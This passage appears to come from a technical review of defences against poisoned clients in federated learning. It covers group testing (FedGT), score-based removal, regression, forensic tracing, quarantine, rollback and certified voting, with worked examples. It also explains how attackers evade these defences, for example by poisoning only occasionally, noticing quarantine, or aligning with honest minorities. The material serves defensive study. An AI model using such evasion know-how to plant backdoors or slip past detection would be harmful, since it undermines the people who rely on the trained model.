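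Such a plan requires every client to take part in every round. If clients join only a fifth of rounds and the server assigns them at random, it takes 11 rounds instead of five to bring the expected number of honest suspects below one. The server clears any client that was absent from a round with an alarm or present in a round without one. This works only if the attacker poisons every round it joins, because the server would clear it after a single honest round.

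Having several attackers slows elimination much more. With five attackers among the 100 clients, an honest client shares its subset with at least one of them 87% of the time. After five rounds, about 47 of the 95 honest clients would still be under suspicion, and it would take 33 rounds to get the expected number below one. Any scheme that uses three models would need at least nine rounds, because there are about 75 million possible sets of five attackers and telling them apart takes at least 27 yes-or-no results. Smaller subsets help because more of them contain no attackers. With 20 subsets of five clients, the expected number of honest suspects drops below one after three rounds.

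Strict elimination also permanently clears an attacker if the test misses their contaminated model even once. If the test misses 5% of contaminated models, it has a 23% chance of clearing a lone attacker within five rounds.

### Models that carry contamination forward

The calculation of $99/3^R$ assumes that an alarm depends only on who trained the model in that round. This isn't true of MMR, where each model keeps its parameters from one round to the next.

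Suppose the attacker trains model B in the first round, C in the second and A in the third. B may still be contaminated in the second round, when a new set of clients trains it, so the server could flag clients that had nothing to do with the attack. By the third round all three models are contaminated, and a server that finds all three abnormal can't rule out any client. If an attacker joins a random model every round, the chance that it has trained all three is 22% after three rounds, 62% after five and 95% after ten.

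Testing only what changed in the latest round is a partial solution, because honest clients that receive a contaminated model may push it back towards normal, so their updates can look different from those of honest clients training clean models. Restoring every model to the same checkpoint before each test would avoid this but would also erase the build-up that makes a slow attack visible.

### Group testing with FedGT

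FedGT (Xhemrishi et al.) avoids inherited contamination by testing groups of clients that all start from the same global model. It borrows from group testing, which finds a few infected people in a large population by pooling their samples. If a pool tests negative, everyone in it is cleared at once. FedGT puts each client in one or more overlapping groups, and secure aggregation gives the server one total per group.

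An assignment matrix $A$ records who is in which group. It has a row for each group and a column for each client, with a 1 where the client belongs to the group. In this invented example, six clients form four groups of three:

| Group | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 | Client 6 | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Positive |
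| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Positive |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Negative |

If the tests are always right, group 4 clears clients 3, 5 and 6, leaving clients 1, 2 and 4. At least two of these must be malicious, because no single client belongs to all three positive groups. But any two of them, or all three, would produce these results.

To decide whether a group tests positive, the server measures how well the group's combined model performs on a small validation set, which plays the same role as a probe set. It also measures the model's position along the direction in which the groups' final-layer weights vary most. Groups with the same number of attackers tend to get similar values, so the server clusters the groups by these two measurements. It labels the cluster with the best average performance clean and the others contaminated. If the groups are too similar to split into clusters,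 they all pass.

These tests can be wrong, so FedGT doesn't rely on strict elimination. Its error model assumes each result is wrong with probability 5%, independently of the others. Independence is doubtful because the groups share clients and the server judges them all against the same best cluster.

The server must also estimate the number of attackers from the number of negative groups. In the example, a single attacker would contaminate two groups and leave two negative. With two attackers, exactly one group is negative in 12 of the 15 possible pairs, or 80%. With three, this happens in 4 of the 20 possible trios, or 20%, and with four or more, every group is contaminated. If one group is negative, the best estimate is therefore two attackers.

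For each client, the decoder then compares how likely the test results $t$ would be if the client were honest ($d_i = 0$) and if it were malicious ($d_i = 1$):

$$L_i = \log\frac{\Pr(t \mid d_i = 0)}{\Pr(t \mid d_i = 1)}$$

A negative value counts against the client. To calculate each probability, the decoder considers every possible combination of honest and malicious clients among the others. For instance, if clients 1 and 2 are the attackers, all four tests in the example are right, which has probability $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$. If client 1 acted alone, group 3 would have to be a false positive, and the probability falls to $0.95^3 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04$. The decoder weights each combination by how common attackers are, here two in six, and adds them up:

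| Clients | Probability of results if honest | Probability of results if malicious | $L_i$ | Chance of being malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.044 | 0.163 | −1.32 | 65% |
| 3, 5 and 6 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 1.56 | 10% |

FedGT can use these values to flag clients in two ways. One version estimates the number of attackers and flags that many clients, starting with the lowest $L_i$. In the example, it would have to pick two of the three clients with identical values. The other version flags every client whose value is below a threshold, which the server sets in advance by simulating attacks and giving missed attackers and false alarms equal weight. It would flag either all or none of clients 1, 2 and 4. If 1 and 2 are the attackers, it could not flag them without also flagging honest client 4, which has the same value because of the groups it was in.

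With 15 clients, the decoder would have to consider 32,768 combinations. To save work, it adds clients one at a time and records only which groups contain an attacker so far, which gives at most 256 records for eight groups. Even this becomes impractical for much larger matrices, and the server would need an approximate method.

### When every group is contaminated

Group testing works only if some groups contain no attackers. If every test is positive, FedGT flags all the clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a matrix for which this is unlikely. Their main design puts 15 clients into eight groups of four. They consider it suitable for up to five attackers, because the chance that every group contains one is then at most 20%.

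But the proposed test can't return eight positives, because it always declares the best-performing cluster clean. If every group contained an attacker, the server would probably clear the least contaminated groups, including the attackers in them. The server's operator may find these missed attackers harder to notice than a mass expulsion.

Decoding becomes unreliable well before every group contains an attacker. Eight yes-or-no tests can produce 256 patterns of results, enough to distinguish the 121 sets of at most two attackers among 15 clients. But there are 455 sets of three attackers and 3,003 sets of five, which means many of these sets must produce the same pattern as another set, even if the tests are perfect.

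Simulations by Xhemrishi and colleagues show the same limit. When 5% of tests were wrong, a combined score for missed attackers and false alarms (lower is better) was 0 with one attacker, 0.07 with three and 0.15 with five. Raising the share of wrong tests to 20% barely changed the scores, which suggests that most errors came from ambiguous patterns rather than faulty tests.

### How well FedGT worked

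In the main experiments, all 15 clients took part in every round. The server tested the groups only once, in the first round for handwritten digits (MNIST) and in the fifth for small photographs (CIFAR-10). Each client had a random share of the same dataset, so honest clients were very similar. The attackers poisoned their data but otherwise trained as instructed.

In the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, malicious clients labelled horses as deer. "Attack accuracy" is the share of horses that the finished model classified as deer. In a broader attack, they shifted every label by one to make the model worse overall. The table compares both versions of FedGT with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Using it limits the attackers' influence without identifying them.

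| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Attack accuracy, 3 attackers | Attack accuracy, 5 attackers | Overall accuracy, 5 attackers | Overall accuracy when 5 attackers shift all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 38.4% | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| Geometric median | 11.1% | 25.2% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 4.3% | 18.6% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| FedGT, threshold | 4.9% | 5.3% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Removing exactly the attackers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 80.5% | 80.9% |

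With five attackers, the threshold version cut attack accuracy from 38.4% to 5.3%, close to the result of removing only the attackers. But overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 76.5%, whereas removing only the attackers would have raised it to 80.5%. The server had probably expelled honest clients too, so the final model lost their data. The version that uses the estimated number of attackers kept overall accuracy higher but reduced attack accuracy less. Its estimate becomes less reliable with more attackers, because with five, an average of only 1.2 of the eight groups contain no attackers.

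These figures describe the finished models and don't show directly how many honest clients the server flagged as malicious. When the attackers shifted all labels, the geometric median also beat both versions of FedGT. If the only goal is an accurate model, the server may therefore do better without trying to identify the malicious clients.

On MNIST, the attackers labelled ones as sevens, and the attack did little damage. With five attackers, the undefended model misclassified 3.2% of ones as sevens, compared with 0.07% for the threshold version, 1.5% for the estimated-number version and 0.17% for the geometric median. Overall accuracy was about 90% in every case.

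In the targeted attacks, the group tests were wrong 5.4% of the time on MNIST and 9.2% on CIFAR-10. The server had an advantage in these tests because it measured performance on the label under attack. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest that a server could find that label by monitoring every label. But the validation set had only 100 images, or about ten per label, so one extra mistake on a horse would lower the measured accuracy for horses by about ten percentage points. On medical images from heterogeneous clients, the method also flagged honest clients.

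A larger test used 30 clients, six of them malicious, in 12 groups of six. In the targeted attack, the threshold version came close on both datasets to the result of removing exactly the attackers. When the attackers shifted all labels, it did about as well as the geometric median.

Testing the groups only once limits the extra communication. Eight groups of four require 32 contributions instead of 15, so the testing round needs about twice as much communication as an ordinary round. But a client that behaves honestly in that round can start poisoning afterwards. The server could repeat the tests with more communication, though each test would still evaluate a single round of training rather than a long-lived model like MMR's.

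### Privacy under secure aggregation

Overlapping groups can reveal more than their size suggests, because the server can add and subtract their totals. In the six-client example, let $x_1$ to $x_6$ be the clients' updates. Adding the totals of groups 1 and 2 and subtracting those of groups 3 and 4 gives

$$2x_1 - 2x_6$$

The server now has a combination that involves only two clients, although every group has three members. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT gives the same privacy as secure aggregation with $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients that can remain in any such combination. In the example, $r$ is 2. In their main design it is 4, so combining the totals never isolates fewer than four clients, whereas ordinary secure aggregation would have mixed all 15.

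Their guarantee covers only the group totals. If the server also collects a total from the clients it didn't flag, in the same round and from the same updates, it can combine that total with the group totals. In the example, the four group totals add up to twice the sum of all six updates. If the server flagged only client 1 and then requested the total of the other five, it could subtract that total from half the sum of the group totals to get client 1's update exactly.

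### Adding up evidence over many rounds

A server that regroups clients every round can judge each client on results from several rounds. *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) randomly divides clients into groups of three and gives all three the same score, based on how their combined update affects the global model. Each member loses a point if performance falls by more than a set margin, appears to gain a point if it improves by more than that margin, and otherwise keeps the same score. (The formula gives −1 for an improvement, but the explanation after it uses +1.) The server removes clients whose running total falls too low.

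In the main experiments, about 37 of 150 clients were malicious and poisoned every round. An honest client would share its group with at least one of them 44% of the time. If clients lost a point whenever their group contained an attacker, attackers would drop below −6 after seven rounds. An honest client would have a 0.3% chance of being grouped with an attacker in all seven, so regrouping should protect honest clients well.

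With the threshold at six points, the server found all the attackers on all four image datasets and wrongly removed between 0% and 4.4% of honest clients. With the threshold at four points, it wrongly removed up to 10.6%, although the calculation above predicts at most 1.6%. Either some clean groups must have lost points, or some attackers must have avoided penalties and stayed long enough to get more of their honest partners removed.

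An attacker who poisons only occasionally could earn points between attacks and stay above the threshold. The server also needs labelled test data to measure performance, although Zhao, Dong and colleagues list not needing clean data on the server as an advantage. With 50 groups contributing in each round, the server would have to measure each group's effect separately, because it can't tell which group caused a change in the finished global model.

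### Regression on group membership

A server can use the size of each divergence as well as whether it crosses a threshold. For every model and round, it records the divergence $y$ and sets $x_k$ to 1 if client $k$ took part and 0 if it didn't. It then fits a regression:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the normal level of divergence, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $\beta_k$ is the extra divergence associated with client $k$.

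Regression improves on a simple average by accounting for which other clients contributed to the same model. Suppose a normal model scores 1 and the attacker adds 3. Over 20 measurements, an honest client appears in seven models, five of them with the attacker, who also appears in two others. The honest client's models score 3.1 on average and the rest score 1.5, so a simple average would wrongly implicate it. Regression would estimate its effect as zero, because models without the attacker score 1 whether or not the honest client contributed.

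Regression can't separate two clients that always appear together, which may happen if devices are available only at certain times of day. With 100 clients there are 101 quantities to estimate, and three models provide only three measurements per round, so an ordinary regression needs at least 34 rounds even without noise. Methods that assume most clients have no effect can need fewer. If the models carry contamination forward, the server has to include membership from earlier rounds or measure only the latest change.

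Squared distance works poorly for the regression because two attackers pushing a model the same way add four times as much to it as one, rather than twice as much. The server could instead measure how far each model's average update moves in a chosen direction. Clients' contributions to that measurement do add up, but with enough different groupings the regression recovers each client's typical contribution, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide.

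In image recognition experiments, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (*Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, 2020) used this kind of leak to rank participants by the quality of their training data, even under secure aggregation. They then used the rankings to detect misbehaviour. The rankings are relative, so someone comes last even when everyone is honest.

### Tracing individual updates

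If the server can read individual updates or models, it can look for the responsible client directly. *FedDebug* (2023) does this with differential testing, a debugging method that gives several programs the same input and compares their outputs. It reports identifying a faulty client with 100% accuracy in at most 2.1% of the time needed for one training round. Like a divergence alarm, it looks for disagreement, but between individual clients' models, so it doesn't need to work out which clients were in which subset.

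*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes FLForensics, a method that starts after a poisoned model is in use. Someone must first notice an input $x$ that the model misclassifies as the attacker's chosen label $y$. The server then examines saved models and updates to identify the clients that caused the error.

Let $w_t$ be the global model in round $t$, $g_t^{(i)}$ client $i$'s update and $\alpha_t$ the step size. The client's influence score is

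$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

The sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. Moving the model's parameters along the gradient $\nabla \ell$ makes the wrong label $y$ less likely for this input, so an update in the opposite direction raises the score. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the step size is 1, an update of (−0.5, 0.5) scores 1.5, while an update of (0.1, 0.2) scores 0.

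An honest client can also score highly if it has many genuine examples of label $y$, because training on them makes the model more likely to choose $y$ for any input. To adjust for this, the server calculates a second score, $s_i'$, using the same label but an unrelated input, such as random noise. Honest clients with many examples of $y$ should score highly on both inputs, but attackers should score highly only on $x$. The server clusters clients by their two scores. Among the clusters with a positive average $s_i$, it flags those where $s_i'$ is small relative to $s_i$.

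Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on five datasets and three types of attack, mostly with 20 malicious clients out of 100. It classified at least 95% of clients correctly in every test and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest ones. On CIFAR-10, it classified every client correctly under two of the attacks and missed two malicious clients under the third. Without its second score, it flagged ten of the 80 honest clients under the first two attacks.

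Under one of those attacks, a method that looks for inconsistent updates during training flagged every honest client and no attackers. FLForensics has an easier task because the server can use a known mistake to determine which effect to look for.

It also worked when only 10% of clients took part in each round, as long as the server saved every round. But the default settings for CIFAR-10 imply about 1,500 rounds of training, so each client would have taken part about 150 times. In a 20-round run like those used to test MMR, each client would have taken part about twice.

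FLForensics needs individual updates, so it can't run under ordinary secure aggregation, and storing them can take a lot of space. The CIFAR-10 records for 150 saved rounds took up 15.2 gigabytes. MMR's language models are much larger, and 20 clients sending uncompressed 320-megabyte updates would produce 6.4 gigabytes in a single round.

When MMR raises an alarm, the server also doesn't have a known mistake to trace. It could take the probe input on which the flagged model differs most from the others, and use it to compare each update with the model that the client received. This might help with attacks that change ordinary behaviour, but it wouldn't work for a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the probe set.

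FLForensics can flag innocent clients if the mistake it starts from was not caused by poisoning. It flags every suspicious cluster whose ratio of $s_i'$ to $s_i$ is at or below the combined ratio for all suspicious clusters. The combined ratio is a weighted average of the individual ones, so at least one cluster is always flagged. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the two inputs produce similar scores in every suspicious cluster, which would indicate an ordinary error.

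FLForensics can misidentify the malicious clients when the attack fails. In one test, the trigger was a white square of two by two pixels, and the backdoor worked on only 0.1% of inputs. FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and flagged ten of the 80 honest ones.

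## What should be done with a flagged client?

Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious, and the server's attribution method flags 90% of malicious clients and 10% of honest ones. On average it flags 4.5 malicious clients and 9.5 honest ones, so a flag is correct only about 32% of the time.

This figure depends heavily on how many clients are attackers. With 20 attackers among the 100 clients, 69% of the same method's flags would be correct, compared with 8% if there were only one attacker. Reducing false alarms also helps a lot. With five attackers and a false-alarm rate of 1%, 83% of flags would be correct.

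A second test can greatly change the odds that a client is malicious, which start at 5 to 95. Each flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or nine, and each clean result divides them by nine.

| Test results | Chance the client is malicious | Chance it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 95% |
| One flag | 32% | 68% |
| Two flags | 81% | 19% |
| Three flags | 97% | 3% |
| One flag, then one clean result | 5% | 95% |

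These figures assume that the tests make independent errors, which may not be true. Suppose the false alarms always come from the same tenth of honest clients, because their data are unusual. After two tests, about four attackers have two flags, but so do all 9.5 of those honest clients. A client with two flags then has a 30% chance of being malicious, slightly lower than for a flagged client after the first test.

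### Isolation, re-weighting and quarantine

Behfar and Mortier don't report how any of MMR's possible responses, such as isolating or re-weighting clients, affected the finished models.

Isolation removes a client and its data from training, as FedGT does with the clients it flags. Re-weighting keeps the client but multiplies its update by a number below one, such as the probability that the client is honest. A server can also quarantine a client, retest it in new subsets, and remove it only if the retest flags it again.

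The next table applies these responses to the 14 flagged clients in the example, assuming that all clients start with equal weight and that the retest is independent of the original test.

| Response | Attackers' share of total weight | Honest clients' data still in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 100% |
| Weight of 0.68 for flagged clients | 3.7% | 97% |
| Isolation of all flagged clients | 0.6% | 90% |
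| Removal only after a second flag | 1.0% | 99% |

Re-weighting does little here after a first flag because flagged attackers keep 68% of their influence, though further flags reduce it to 19% and then 3%. Attackers could also offset the first reduction by scaling up their updates by a factor of about 1.5, so the server would need to limit the length of updates too.

The best response depends on how the cost of a missed attacker compares with the cost of losing an honest client's data. Let $C_m$ be the cost of keeping a malicious client at full weight, $C_h$ the cost of removing an honest one, and $\pi$ the probability that the flagged client is malicious. If both costs are proportional to the weight $w$ that the client keeps or loses, the expected cost is

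$$w\,\pi\,C_m + (1-w)(1-\pi)\,C_h$$

This is a straight line in $w$, so the lowest cost is always at one end. The server should either remove the client or leave its weight alone, and a weight in between is never better than both. Removal is the cheaper option if

$$\frac{C_m}{C_h} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

After one flag, the right-hand side is about 2.1, so the server should remove the client only if missing an attacker does more than twice as much harm as losing an honest client. After two independent flags, removal makes sense even if missing an attacker does only a quarter as much harm as losing an honest client.

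Partial weights make sense when small amounts of poison do disproportionately little harm. If the costs grow with $w^2$ and $(1-w)^2$ instead, the best weight is

$$w = \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_h}{\pi\,C_m + (1-\pi)\,C_h}$$

When the two mistakes are equally harmful, this equals the probability of honesty, 0.68. When missing an attacker is ten times as harmful, it falls to 0.17. Assuming that harm grows with the square of the error is plausible for an attack that makes the whole model slightly worse, because small changes to a well-trained model usually do little damage. The assumption fits a backdoor less well, because a backdoor might still work at two-thirds of its original strength.

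Quarantine loses less than immediate removal when the server can wait and the retest provides new information. The server can improve the retest by grouping each suspect with unflagged clients. In the example, an average of only 0.5 of the 86 unflagged clients are malicious, so a random nine of them have a 5% chance of including an attacker. The chance is about 37% for nine clients drawn at random from the whole population.

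The server should run the retest on a separate copy of the model and then discard the copy, so that the suspect can't keep poisoning the real one. It should also hide the quarantine, because an attacker who notices it can behave honestly until it ends. Even if the quarantine is hidden, an attacker who poisons half the time and otherwise looks honest would have only a 50% chance of a second flag.

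*SMTFL* removes clients after repeated bad scores. When Zhao and colleagues raised the removal threshold from four points to eight, the highest share of honest clients wrongly removed on any of their four datasets fell from 10.6% to 1.0%, and the server still found every attacker. But the higher threshold also let attackers stay longer. In a 30-round run, a client that lost a point every round would leave after five rounds at the lower threshold and after nine at the higher one.

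Wrongly removing honest clients had little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, the finished model scored 96.2% at the four-point threshold, where the server had removed 7% of honest clients, and 95.9% at six points, where it had removed none. Losing honest data may therefore do little harm when many other clients hold similar examples. If the removed clients held most of the examples of something rare, the model could become much worse at recognizing it with little change in overall accuracy.

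### Undoing past influence

Excluding a client stops its future updates, but its past updates remain part of the model. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) discusses this problem for vehicles that jointly train a model to recognise road conditions. If malicious vehicles label uneven roads as smooth, the shared model can keep making that mistake long after the server has excluded them.

Liu and Papadimitratos use a system that raises or lowers each client's rating every round, excludes clients whose rating falls too low, and then tries to remove those clients' past contributions from the model. They report performance close to that of training without an attack, although this reflects better detection and exclusion as well as the removal.

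The simplest repair is to subtract the attacker's past updates, as *SMTFL* does. This can go wrong because honest clients have already responded to the poison. Suppose a model is a single number, its ideal value is 10, and honest clients move it halfway there each round. Without an attack, it goes from 0 to 5 and then to 7.5. If an attacker subtracts 4 in the first round, the model reaches only 1, and honest clients then move it to 5.5. Adding the 4 back gives 9.5, which happens to be closer to the ideal value but is just as far from the clean result of 7.5 as the poisoned model was.

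Retraining from scratch without the excluded clients avoids this problem but repeats all the work. *FedRecover* (2022) reduces the clients' share of that work by having the server estimate most of their updates. The server saves every global model and every client's updates during the original training. After excluding the attackers, it starts a new model and uses the saved records to estimate what each remaining client would have sent. The estimation errors can build up, so the server asks clients for exact updates in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal.

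Saving the full training history takes a lot of space. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, propose Crab, a system that saves only the rounds in which the global model changed most and, within those rounds, only the updates from the clients that contributed most to the change. After identifying the attackers, the server estimates how much they affected each saved model. It then returns to the latest model they affected only slightly, and the remaining clients continue training from there.

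Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit, under certain assumptions, on the difference between the recovered model and one retrained from scratch. But this guarantee is less useful if the server's list of attackers is incomplete, because any attacker it missed would take part in the retraining too. With five attackers and an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the server would catch all five only 59% of the time.

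Restoring an earlier model, or rollback, therefore requires a model saved before the serious damage, a way to tell when that damage began, and a reliable enough list of clients to exclude. Without that list, the attackers can poison the restored model again.

MMR's later checkpoints may not meet the first requirement, because the server may have merged a contaminated model into them. Behfar and Mortier don't specify how the server merges the models. If it averaged them, the checkpoint in the nine-client example would be 1.37, compared with 1.04 from the honest clients alone. Restoring model B from that checkpoint would remove about two-thirds of B's error, but restoring all three models from it would spread the remaining error to A and C. Taking the median would give 1.1 instead, but this method works only if most models are clean.

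Returning to the clean starting model would discard all training, but even early checkpoints may be unsafe. If five attackers each take part in a fifth of rounds, the chance that none has contributed falls to 11% after two rounds and 4% after three.

### Voting without accusing anyone

A server can avoid many of these decisions by keeping all the subset models and taking a vote among their predictions. *FLCert*, the successor to the 2021 voting system of Cao, Jia and Gong, has a version that puts each client in exactly one group. The server assigns clients to groups by applying a hash function, which turns any input into a seemingly random number, to their user IDs. Clients can't change their IDs after registration, so they can't move to another group.

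A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading label $y$ to the runner-up $z$, which reduces the lead by two. If $n_y$ and $n_z$ are the numbers of votes without an attack, the prediction is safe from any attack by up to

$$m^* = \left\lfloor\frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

malicious clients. The brackets mean rounding down, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to $z$ and 0 if it would go to $y$. If 15 models vote for $y$ and five for $z$, five malicious clients can produce at most a 10–10 tie. The prediction therefore tolerates five malicious clients if ties go to $y$ and four if they go to $z$.

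Cao and colleagues make training deterministic by fixing all its random choices, so a group without attackers always produces the same model. The proof doesn't depend on how the attackers behave or whether the server can detect them. It also works in reverse, so if the server sees a 15–5 vote and no more than four clients are malicious, it can conclude that an ensemble trained only by honest clients would have chosen the same label.

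That label can still be wrong. Certified accuracy at $m$ malicious clients is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose $m^*$ is at least $m$. Suppose 20 models vote on four inputs, with ties going to the leading label. The votes are 18–2, 15–5 and 11–9 for the correct label on three inputs, and 14–6 for a wrong label on the fourth. The three correct predictions stay the same with up to eight, five and one malicious clients, respectively. Certified accuracy is 75% at one malicious client, 50% at five and 25% at six. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, so accuracy under a real attack may be higher.

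In the 2021 system, one attacker can affect many models because the subsets can overlap. The guarantee therefore holds only if the leading label's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2s$, where $s$ is the share of all possible subsets that contain an attacker. The results below come from Cao and colleagues' 2021 tests with random subsets and their later tests with separate groups.

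| Task | Clients | Models | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 | 500 random subsets of 10 | 88% with 20 malicious clients, 0% with 61 |
| MNIST, highly heterogeneous data | 1,000 | 500 random subsets of 10 | 83% with 10 malicious clients |
| Activity recognition from phone sensors | 30 | All 435 possible pairs | 0% with 9 malicious clients |
| MNIST, similar data | 1,000 | 500 separate groups | 81% with 100 malicious clients |
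| MNIST, moderately heterogeneous data | 1,000 | 500 separate groups | At most 74% with 100 malicious clients |

The drops to zero follow from the formula. With nine malicious clients among 30, slightly more than half of all pairs contain an attacker, so even a unanimous vote isn't safe. With 61 among 1,000, about 47% of subsets of ten contain one, so a label needs a lead of about 94 percentage points. The server can train models on only a sample of the possible subsets. Once it allows for sampling error, even a unanimous vote of 500 models falls just short of that lead.

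By comparison, a single model trained by ordinary averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with just one malicious client, because that client can change the average arbitrarily.

Voting can also resist backdoors when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Cao and colleagues found similar certified accuracy on inputs with and without a trigger. The triggers were small, so they usually didn't change the predictions of models from clean groups.

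MMR can't offer the same guarantee while it rotates clients between models. If it kept its clients in fixed, separate groups, a unanimous vote of three models would tolerate one malicious client, and a unanimous vote of five would tolerate two. Tolerating five would take at least ten or 11 models, depending on how ties are broken.

### What voting costs

Training separate models does not have to create more work for clients. In a test with 500 groups, Cao and colleagues compared their system with a single model that trained for 1,000 rounds and used a tenth of the clients in each round, so each client took part in 100 rounds on average. In the separate groups, every client trained its own group's model for 100 rounds, which was the same amount of work. With 100 malicious clients, the system's certified accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% after longer training. The group models needed fewer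 rounds because each had to fit the data of only about two clients.

Using the finished system takes more storage and computation, because the server has to store every model and run all of them for each prediction. Cao and colleagues consider this acceptable, since the models can run in parallel and the server can compress them, but their digit classifiers were small. Five hundred language models of 320 megabytes each would need 160 gigabytes, and all of them would have to run for every word of generated text. Honest language models may also split their votes between equally good words, which would reduce the winning word's lead and weaken the guarantee.

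Giving each model fewer clients also makes it less accurate. Cao and colleagues found that using more groups improved security but reduced accuracy when there was no attack. In attack tests with 200 groups, a single model generally did as well as voting or better when few or no clients were malicious, and voting did better when many were. The exception was FLTrust, a method that judges updates using a small clean dataset on the server, which performed well with either a single model or a vote.

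Voting can also reduce accuracy on rare inputs. If only one group has seen a rare kind of example, the other models can outvote that group's model on those inputs.

A server can combine voting with investigation. Voting reduces the harm from a missed attacker, so the server can require more evidence before removing anyone. If missing an attacker then does half as much harm as removing an honest client, removal is worthwhile only when the chance that the client is malicious exceeds 67%. In the opening example, it would take two independent flags to exceed that threshold.

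## Can honest clients with unusual data be told apart from attackers?

Divergence alone can't distinguish honest clients with unusual data from attackers, because both can send exactly the same update, as the nine-client example showed.

The average divergence has the same problem. Suppose a share $r$ of clients are honest but have unusual data, and their average update differs from the majority's by $v$. The calculation for the attackers' bias in Theorem 1 also applies to this group, so the variance it adds is

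$$r(1-r)\|v\|^2$$

This has the same form as the attackers' term, $p(1-p)\|b\|^2$. A 20% honest minority adds $0.16\|v\|^2$ and 5% attackers add $0.0475\|b\|^2$, so if the two shifts are equally long, the minority adds 3.4 times as much. The attackers' shift would have to be 1.8 times as long as the minority's to add the same amount.

The consequences depend on whether the minority was present when the server learned its normal range. Suppose ordinary variation between clients is 1 and $\|v\|^2$ is 10. If the minority joins later, for example because its phones are in another time zone, the expected divergence rises by 160% and sets off a false alarm. If the minority was there all along, the normal level is 2.6, and an attack that would raise divergence by 4.75% without the minority raises it by only 1.8%, which is easier to miss.

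Attackers can hide even better by pushing in the same direction as the minority. If the shifts are equal, the two groups act as one group of 25%, which adds $0.1875\|v\|^2$ instead of $0.16\|v\|^2$. The attackers then contribute only $0.0275\|v\|^2$, down from $0.0475\|v\|^2$.

Tracing the divergence to individual clients doesn't show whether they are malicious. Regression on group membership would correctly find that each minority client moves its models away from the others, and more rounds would only make that estimate more precise.

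### What the updates can't reveal

Suppose 95 of 100 clients send an update of 0 and the other five send 1. If all 100 are honest, the correct average is 0.05. If the five are attackers, the correct average is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases and has to give the same answer, so it is wrong by at least 0.025 in one of them. More generally, if a fraction $r$ of clients send updates that differ from the rest by $v$, the error in one of the two cases is at least $r\|v\|/2$. More rounds don't help if attackers can imitate the group's updates in every round.

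The size of a group of similar clients can show that some of them are honest. If the server's operator knows that at most five of the 100 clients are malicious, a group of 20 must include at least 15 honest ones. A group of five or fewer could consist entirely of attackers, so the smallest groups are the hardest to distinguish from attackers.

A published guarantee for a related problem also weakens as honest clients differ more from one another. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies models that give a set of possible answers with a chosen probability, such as 90%, of including the right one. To calibrate these sets, each client sends the server a histogram of how poorly the model's predictions fit the client's data. The server discards the histograms farthest from their nearest neighbours.

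Kang and colleagues prove limits on how much the true probability can differ from the chosen one. One term in those limits is proportional to the largest expected difference between two honest clients' histograms and to $1/(1-\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the number of malicious clients divided by the number of honest ones. The second factor is about 1.1 when 10% of clients are malicious and 3 when 40% are. Giving every client ten times as much data wouldn't shrink this term, because it depends on the ratio between malicious and honest sample sizes.

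The result applies to calibrating a finished model, not to training one. It also bounds the error of one method but does not rule out a better one.

### Defences that reject rare data

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when attackers and honest clients have the same rare images. They used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which don't appear in CIFAR-10. The attacker labelled them "truck", while ten honest clients labelled them "airplane". The only difference that matters is the labels, which the server never sees.

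The server sampled ten of 200 clients in each round and used either Krum or Multi-Krum as a defence. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum keeps several. Krum never selected an update from any client with the plane photographs, honest or malicious. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several honest clients with those photographs appeared in the same round. With random sampling, an honest client from this group would share its round with another about 35% of the time.

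In another test, 90 clients had similar data and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from WOW Airlines. Krum kept out the attacker but also rejected that honest client, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Wang and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the model's lowest accuracy on any client's data by its highest. The undefended model scored higher because it had learned from the unusual client.

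Rejecting honest clients with unusual data can also remove a partial defence against backdoors. The backdoor became weaker when honest clients held some of the same rare examples as the attacker but with correct labels, probably because their training partly erased it. It was still fairly strong when they held half of the examples.

Attackers can also adjust their updates to pass the test. Attackers who kept their updates within a carefully chosen distance of the global model got past every defence tested. Krum sometimes made the attack stronger by selecting the malicious update and discarding honest ones. An honest client with rare data has no reason to disguise its update, so a strict filter can exclude it while admitting the attacker.

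Defences that reject no one can have a similar effect. When the server instead added random noise to the combined model, the backdoor weakened, but accuracy fell more on Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10's own planes.

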